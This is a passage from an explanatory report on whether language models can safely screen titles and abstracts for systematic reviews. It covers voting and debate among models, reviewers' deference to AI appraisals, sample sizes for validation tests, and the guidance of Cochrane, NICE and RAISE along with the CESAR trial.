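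The 1,647 records are the fairer test because the team hadn't used them to write the prompt. Subtracting the first set from the totals leaves one miss among 187 relevant records, so sensitivity remained high, but precision fell from 92% to 82%. The reference standard for these records was one assistant's judgment, so a relevant record that both the assistant and the models rejected wouldn't count as a miss.

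The team also applied the rule to four published datasets, using other researchers' saved decisions from older GPT models, Llama and Phi. The table shows all six results. The last row includes the records in the row above it.

| Dataset | Records | Share automated | Sensitivity of majority vote, all records | Sensitivity where all three agreed | Precision where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
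| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 79% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Meijboom | 132 | 57% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Menon | 173 | 61% | 81% | 85% | 100% |
| Measles | 1,998 | 82% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Own review, first 471 | 471 | 85% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Own review, all classified | 2,499 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 84% |

Hilkenmeier and colleagues report that unanimity was significantly better than a majority vote on every measure. Unanimity scored higher because it leaves out the records on which the models disagree, while a majority vote has to decide those too. When three models agree, both rules give the same decision. A fair comparison would include people's decisions on the disputed records.

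Disputed records need more attention. In the first 471 records, the published scores imply that a majority vote would have been wrong on about 17 of the 69 disputed records (a quarter), compared with 5 of the 402 others. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when small open models sorted 1,020 trial abstracts by whether the trial tested a drug. When three models all agreed, they were typically right 98.2% of the time, but they agreed on only 76.1% of the abstracts. Accepting an answer shared by at least two of the three covered almost all of the abstracts but lowered accuracy to 92.9%.

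In two of the published datasets, all three models still excluded many relevant records, which no person would have seen again. They excluded about 4 of 27 relevant records in the Menon set and, going by the published scores, about 60 of more than 500 in the measles set.

The workflow includes a stop criterion meant to catch such failures. A team should return to manual screening if alpha is below 0.8 or F1 is below 0.9 on the records where the models agree. The Menon set passes, with an alpha of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.92, and so does the measles set. The Meijboom set fails because the models kept too many irrelevant records, although they missed no relevant ones. A minimum sensitivity would have been a more useful criterion.

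Hilkenmeier and colleagues report a saving of over 70% in human work, with 1,458 decisions instead of the 5,028 needed for two people to screen everything. The 1,458 includes two decisions for each of the first 471 records, but three people screened those records. Counting all three gives 1,929 decisions, a saving of 62%. Neither total includes the extra check of the 1,647 records, which a team wouldn't normally do.

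### Averaging scores or letting models debate

Models can also exchange arguments before they decide. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared this with simple averaging on 66,622 records from 28 Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered a question about every inclusion criterion. A separate program turned the answers into scores, and each record's total score determined its place in the reading order.

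In the debate, each model saw the others' answers and reasons and could change its own answer. The researchers also had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the three answers and either give its own verdict or grade the answers so that better ones counted for more.

The table shows the work saved at 95% sensitivity. This is the share of records still unread when a reviewer has found 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that would be unread if the order were random.

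| Method | 20 treatment reviews | 8 diagnostic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48.1% | 52.9% |
| Average of three models | 60.6% | 68.0% |
| Best model after debate | 59.9% | 57.3% |
| Average of three models after debate | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| Verdict by a stronger model | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| Scores weighted by a stronger model | 52.5% | 59.3% |

Averaging did as well as debate on the treatment reviews and better on the diagnostic ones. It cost about $111 for all 28 reviews, compared with $526 for averaging after a debate and $1,613 for using the stronger model. Debate helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, the most, but it also made the models' scores more alike. After the debate, Haiku's scores were closer to the other two models' original scores than to its own. Averaging works partly because the models' errors cancel out, and fewer errors cancel once the models have adopted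 each other's answers.

These savings are theoretical, because a team screening a new review doesn't know when it has found 95% of the relevant records. The test measured how well each method ranked the records, so it doesn't show how many studies a yes-or-no vote would miss.

### What people should read

When a model replaces one of two human screeners, the other person still reads every abstract. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* cites an earlier result in which a model cut the second reviewer's workload by 93%, which reduces the pair's total workload by slightly less than half.

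Under the union rule, a person can get the same result by reading only the records that the model rejected, because the ones it kept go to full-text reading anyway. In the gaze review, the lead and GPT-5.4 would have reached the same 307 eligible studies if the lead had read only 638 abstracts instead of 1,131 and made the same decisions. This saves little reading when the model rejects 95% of the records, so teams often check only a sample of the rejected records.

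Checking a sample of excluded records can reveal misses but doesn't recover most of them. In *SciLitBench*, people checked 500 of the records the models had excluded and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the models would have excluded about 147 relevant records and found 92% of the total. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true percentage found could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

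If people only judge disagreements between models, they read less but never see the eligible studies that both models reject. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 disagreed on 433 records and both rejected another 311, which included 21 eligible studies. Even if a person had judged every disagreement correctly, sensitivity would have been only 93%. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review in which people settled disagreements between a DeepSeek and a Mistral model, warns that two language models aren't statistically independent evidence that a decision is correct.

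People may also defer to the model. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports preregistered experiments in which 977 participants screened abstracts, some with an AI's appraisal. The appraisals strongly and consistently biased the decisions of Western graduate students, Asian participants with bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. The journal's prestige had much less effect.

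The gaze review's lead and students screened without seeing the model's decisions, so a person who sees the model's answer first is a weaker check than that review suggests. Hilkenmeier's team removed the models' answers from the file before the research assistant judged the disputed records. Someone who checks only exclusions knows the model excluded every record, even if the file doesn't show its answers, but a team can hide the model's decisions by mixing in some records it kept.

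Reviewers' tendency to defer to models also makes some evidence in the models' favour harder to interpret. In the test by Courvoisier and colleagues, a reviewer rechecked 88 human classifications that at least four models had contradicted, and sided with the models on 38. The reviewer could see the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them to change some classifications that were correct.

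### The cost of each extra study

The table shows how each addition to a single screener would have changed the screening results in the gaze review under the union rule. "Extra records" are the additional records that would go to full-text reading.

| Starting with | Adding | Extra eligible studies | Extra records | Extra records per extra study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Review lead | 46 | 155 | 3.4 |
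| GPT-5.4 | Second GPT-5.4 run | 15 | 55 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Students | 35 | 155 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 | 34 | 327 | 9.6 |
| Review lead | Students | 48 | 170 | 3.5 |
| Review lead | GPT-5.4 | 45 | 171 | 3.8 |
| Review lead | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 285 | 5.9 |

A rerun of GPT-5.4 adds about as few irrelevant records per extra study found as a person does, and nobody has to read more abstracts. But it recovers only 15 of the 55 studies the first run missed, while the lead reviewer recovers 46. Gemini 3 recovers 34 but keeps many irrelevant records.

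The gaze review added few extra records per additional study because 28% of its records were eligible. In the Cochrane test, where about one record in 440 was relevant, adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o found nine more studies and added roughly 440 irrelevant records, or about 50 per study. Finding the last few studies can add even more records per study. In *SciLitBench*, raising the sensitivity of a group of models from 98% to 100% lowered its precision from 41% to 27.5%, or about 60 extra records per extra study. That estimate is rough because the difference in sensitivity came from a single relevant record.

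For a review like the one on gaze, the best trade-off between studies found and human work comes from having one person who knows the topic and one strong model screen separately under the union rule. The pair found 97% of the known eligible studies, almost as many as the two human screenings, and left the same amount of full-text reading. If the team can't have a person read every abstract the model rejects, adding a second model from another developer recovers more studies than rerunning the first, but it is worth adding only if it doesn't keep too many irrelevant records.

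## What should a review team check before a model may exclude records?

A team should test its exact model and prompt on a random sample of its own records, because accuracy varies too much between reviews for published results to predict how the model will perform on a new one. To show with 95% confidence that a model keeps at least 95% of relevant records, the sample needs 59 relevant records and the model must miss none. If 3% of the records are relevant, people have to label about 2,000 to find that many, so the model can save little work in a small review.

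### A test on the team's own records

1. Before seeing any results, the team writes down what share of relevant records it is willing to lose and what it will do if the model loses more. Madeyski and colleagues recommend changing the prompt or model, or returning to human screening.
2. Two people independently label a random sample of the records without seeing the model's answers.
3. The team splits the sample at random. It uses the smaller part to settle the prompt, model, batch size and settings, and then changes nothing.
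4. The model screens the larger part, and the team counts the relevant records it missed.
5. The model screens the larger part again, and the team compares the two runs record by record.
6. People reread every record where the model and the human label disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree.
7. After the model has screened the rest of the search, people check a random sample of its exclusions.

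If the model fails and the team rewrites the prompt, the team needs fresh records to test it, because the records the model failed on can't be reused as a test. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, also call for separate data to develop and evaluate prompts.

The second run shows how many decisions change, but it doesn't add to the 59 relevant records because it screens the same ones. If many decisions change, the team can keep every record that either run keeps. The team should then score that combined rule, since it will apply that rule to the remaining records.

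The final sample of exclusions can detect a large failure but not a small one. Suppose the model screens the last 8,000 records of a search, 240 of them relevant, and excludes about 7,000. At 95% sensitivity, it excludes 12 relevant records, and a check of 500 random exclusions has about a 41% chance of finding none of them. If sensitivity has dropped to 70%, it excludes 72 relevant records, and the chance of finding none is only about 0.5%.

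### Why 59 relevant records

If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, the chance that it keeps all of n relevant records is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The table gives the numbers for other targets, always with no misses and 95% confidence.

| Sensitivity to show | Relevant records needed | Records to label at 1% prevalence | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
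| 80% | 14 | 1,400 | 467 | 140 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 967 | 290 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 1,967 | 590 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 9,967 | 2,990 |

These figures are averages. At 3% prevalence, a team would have to label about 2,400 records to be 95% sure of getting 59 relevant ones. The team could reach 59 sooner by adding studies it knows from earlier reviews, but those are probably easier to recognise than other relevant studies.

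A model with a true sensitivity of 99% would still fail this test 45% of the time by missing at least one of the 59 records. A team can allow for this by planning a larger test that permits one miss among 93 relevant records or two among 124. It has to choose the size beforehand. If it starts with 59 records and extends the test to 93 only after a single miss, a model with 95% sensitivity passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

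Madeyski and colleagues give a lower confidence limit of 0.8 for sensitivity as an example of an acceptable result. Testing the model on fourteen relevant records would be enough to show that if the model finds them all, but it could still be missing up to one relevant study in five.

### What remains of the saving

People would have had to screen the labelled records anyway, so labelling them isn't extra work, but the model can save work only on the remaining records. The table assumes 3% prevalence, 2,000 test records and a model that excludes 90% of irrelevant records. It leaves out any records used to write the prompt.

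| Records in the search | Left for the model | Excluded without a person reading them | Share of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 870 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,620 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,980 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 15,710 | 79% |

Writing the prompt also takes time, and Homiar and colleagues spent 30 to 40 hours on theirs. If two people each need 15 seconds per record, a team must avoid screening about 4,200 records by hand to recover 35 hours, which would require a search that returns about 6,800. If the prompt took one working day to write, the team would recover that time with a search that returns about 3,100.

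Many reviews are smaller than that. Waffenschmidt (2025) reports that searches at IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing health technologies, mostly return between 100 and 5,000 records. IQWiG's rule of thumb is that 1,000 records lead to 100 full texts and 10 included studies. At those rates, testing a model against people's decisions about which records to read in full would require 590 labels, which is feasible in many of these reviews. Testing it against final inclusions would require 5,900, more than most of the searches return.

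A small review can justify a shorter test, because people have already screened much of it. Suppose a search has 3,000 records, 90 of them relevant. The team labels 1,200 and finds 36 relevant ones, and the model misses none of them. This shows a sensitivity of at least 92%. At 92%, the model would miss about four of the 54 relevant records left, and the review would still keep 95% of the 90.

### Reusing a prompt in a living review

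The effort is more likely to be worthwhile for a living review, which a team updates continually. The team writes the prompt once, and each update adds relevant records to the test set. When the provider retires a model, the team can test the replacement against the stored labels. Sending 2,000 records one at a time would cost about $5 in input tokens, at the token counts and GPT-5.2 price used earlier.

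Old labels don't test how the model handles new terminology, and a newer model may have been trained on the published review, so people should also label a random sample from each update. One test isn't enough, since GPT-4o's sensitivity dropped in the second update of the dopamine review.

### What institutions ask for

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They remain responsible for the results and must use AI with human oversight.

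The statement doesn't ban models from excluding records, and it doesn't require a person to read every excluded record. Flemyng and colleagues write that human oversight is founded on the review team weighing the risks and benefits itself. They add that a team may need to pilot a tool within its review, depending on how certain it is about the tool, and has to decide whether the potential gain is worth the effort.

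More recent guidance is stricter about testing. In a 2026 presentation, *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz list screening among the uses that require validation within the review. In their example, a team updates a living review on climate change and health for national policymakers. The model may make the screening decisions if it performs well enough, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it may only make suggestions.

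Both documents draw on RAISE, whose first version appeared in September 2024. More than 30 authors from different organisations have worked on it, and the fourth version came out in March 2026. It now consists of three papers, on recommendations for each role, on building and evaluating tools, and on choosing and using them. The third contains a framework with five questions:

- What is the tool for?
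- Where did its training and test data come from?
- Has anyone validated it, and does it perform well enough?
- Can the team use it competently?
- Are its terms of use and documentation acceptable?

The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with precautions or stop. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to consider stopping if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, or if the team can't audit the outputs. But RAISE sets no pass mark, and Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on one. According to Cochrane's November 2026 webinar *Building and evaluating AI tools*, the guidance on evaluation is also meant for review teams that write their own prompts.

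Health technology agencies, which assess evidence on treatments for health systems, put more emphasis on human involvement. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, England's agency, NICE, says that AI should augment human involvement, not replace it. Organisations that submit evidence to NICE should discuss their plans with the agency, validate the method and present the results. In *How this position statement was developed*, NICE accepts that language model prompts may support both title and full-text screening. Letting a model exclude records that nobody reads would be hard to reconcile with NICE's position that AI should not replace people, although NICE doesn't address that case directly.

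Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the NICE guidance. IQWiG's standard, as Waffenschmidt describes it, is stricter than Cochrane's because two people independently carry out every selection step.

### The CESAR trial

Cochrane considered otto-SR for a trial called CESAR, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the design comes from platform trials of COVID-19 treatments, which compared several drugs with one control group and added or dropped drugs during the trial. In CESAR, the shared control is the usual human work on 10 to 15 review updates. The researchers assign tools to updates by block randomisation, which keeps the numbers balanced, and compare human, partly automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening,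 full-text screening and data extraction.

Cochrane received 48 proposals for its AI study and started with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, keeping five more in reserve. To test stability, the researchers run each fully automated task ten times in one day. They also grade errors by severity and trace their effects on the review's results. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified these effects for AI.

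A tool is ruled out for screening if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is below 95%. Both limits come from a survey of the expectations of people who use or produce reviews. The second limit removes tools whose sensitivity is almost certainly below 95%, but a tool that passes may still fall short of 95%. For example, a tool that missed 6 of 59 relevant records (10%) would pass both limits.

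CESAR will provide evidence from working reviews, but its sensitivity estimates may be imprecise because review updates can add very few studies. The first update to the dopamine review added one study and the second added two. The reviews are also a convenience sample, and the planned analysis is exploratory. Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund the trial, and Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

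The team planned to pilot the protocol with two groups of review authors, analyse interim data in mid-2026 and publish results late that year. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings before the end of the year, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

### What a report has to state

Flemyng and colleagues require authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements about eligibility. Authors should report the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the evidence that it suits the review, its limitations and any interests they have in it. Where possible, they should also publish the prompts, outputs and code. PRISMA, the main reporting checklist for systematic reviews, already covers automation tools, and Cochrane has added a subheading on AI use to all its reviews.

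The statement's template for protocols has a general space for "parameters" but doesn't mention batch size, the number of runs or the decision rule. Readers need all of these to interpret a result:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Two versions of GPT-3.5 differed twofold in how many records they could safely exclude |
| Dates of the runs | Providers can change a model or its interface without changing the name |
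| Full prompt, with criteria | On one set of records, rewording changed the misses from 16 to 0 |
| Batch size | GPT-5 mini's sensitivity fell from 0.99 at 100 records per request to 0.88 at 200 |
| Temperature, reasoning level and other settings | Some interfaces silently ignore them |
| Number of runs | One run can't show which decisions change |
| Decision rule | Cut-offs, unclear or unreadable answers and disagreements between runs all affect what the model excludes |

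The accuracy results should include the numbers of correct and incorrect inclusions and exclusions. Madeyski and colleagues provide a table template for these four counts, the share of unusable answers and a confidence interval. They also want authors to state whether the model could have seen the test data in training.

### Should people have to pass the same test?

Supporters of human checks on exclusions argue that authors can't take responsibility for decisions nobody examined. Flemyng and Lenkewitz write that AI should be "a companion, not a replacement". A person who reads the exclusions may also notice when a badly worded criterion keeps ruling out the same kind of study.

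Others want to remove people from screening altogether. *Loon Lens 1.0 Validation*, by Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues, tested a tool designed to screen titles and abstracts without human reviewers. At a 2026 meeting hosted by IQWiG, Mikkel Vembye of the Danish Center for Social Science Research predicted that screening as we know it will largely disappear within ten years. Vembye's own paper with Christensen and colleagues, *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners*, makes a more limited proposal, to use the models as second screeners while a person still reads every record.

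Human screeners don't have to pass a test like this one, and most would fail it. A pair with the 97.5% sensitivity measured in the 2020 trial would find all 59 relevant records only 22% of the time. A single screener, at 86.6%, would do so about once in 5,000 attempts. Yet rapid reviews often rely on one person, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer to reduce the risk of missed studies. Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to measure how many studies competent pairs miss, since nobody can set a reasonable limit for models without knowing that.

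A team can measure how often people miss relevant records in its own test, without extra labelling. Two people label the sample independently, so the team can compare each person's first decisions with the labels they finally agree on. This somewhat overstates the people's accuracy, because they set the standard themselves. If the model is to replace one of them, the team could require it to miss no more relevant records than that person did. With 59 relevant records, only a large difference would be clear. If the person missed eight and the model missed three different ones, two equally good screeners would differ by at least that much about 23% of the time by chance.
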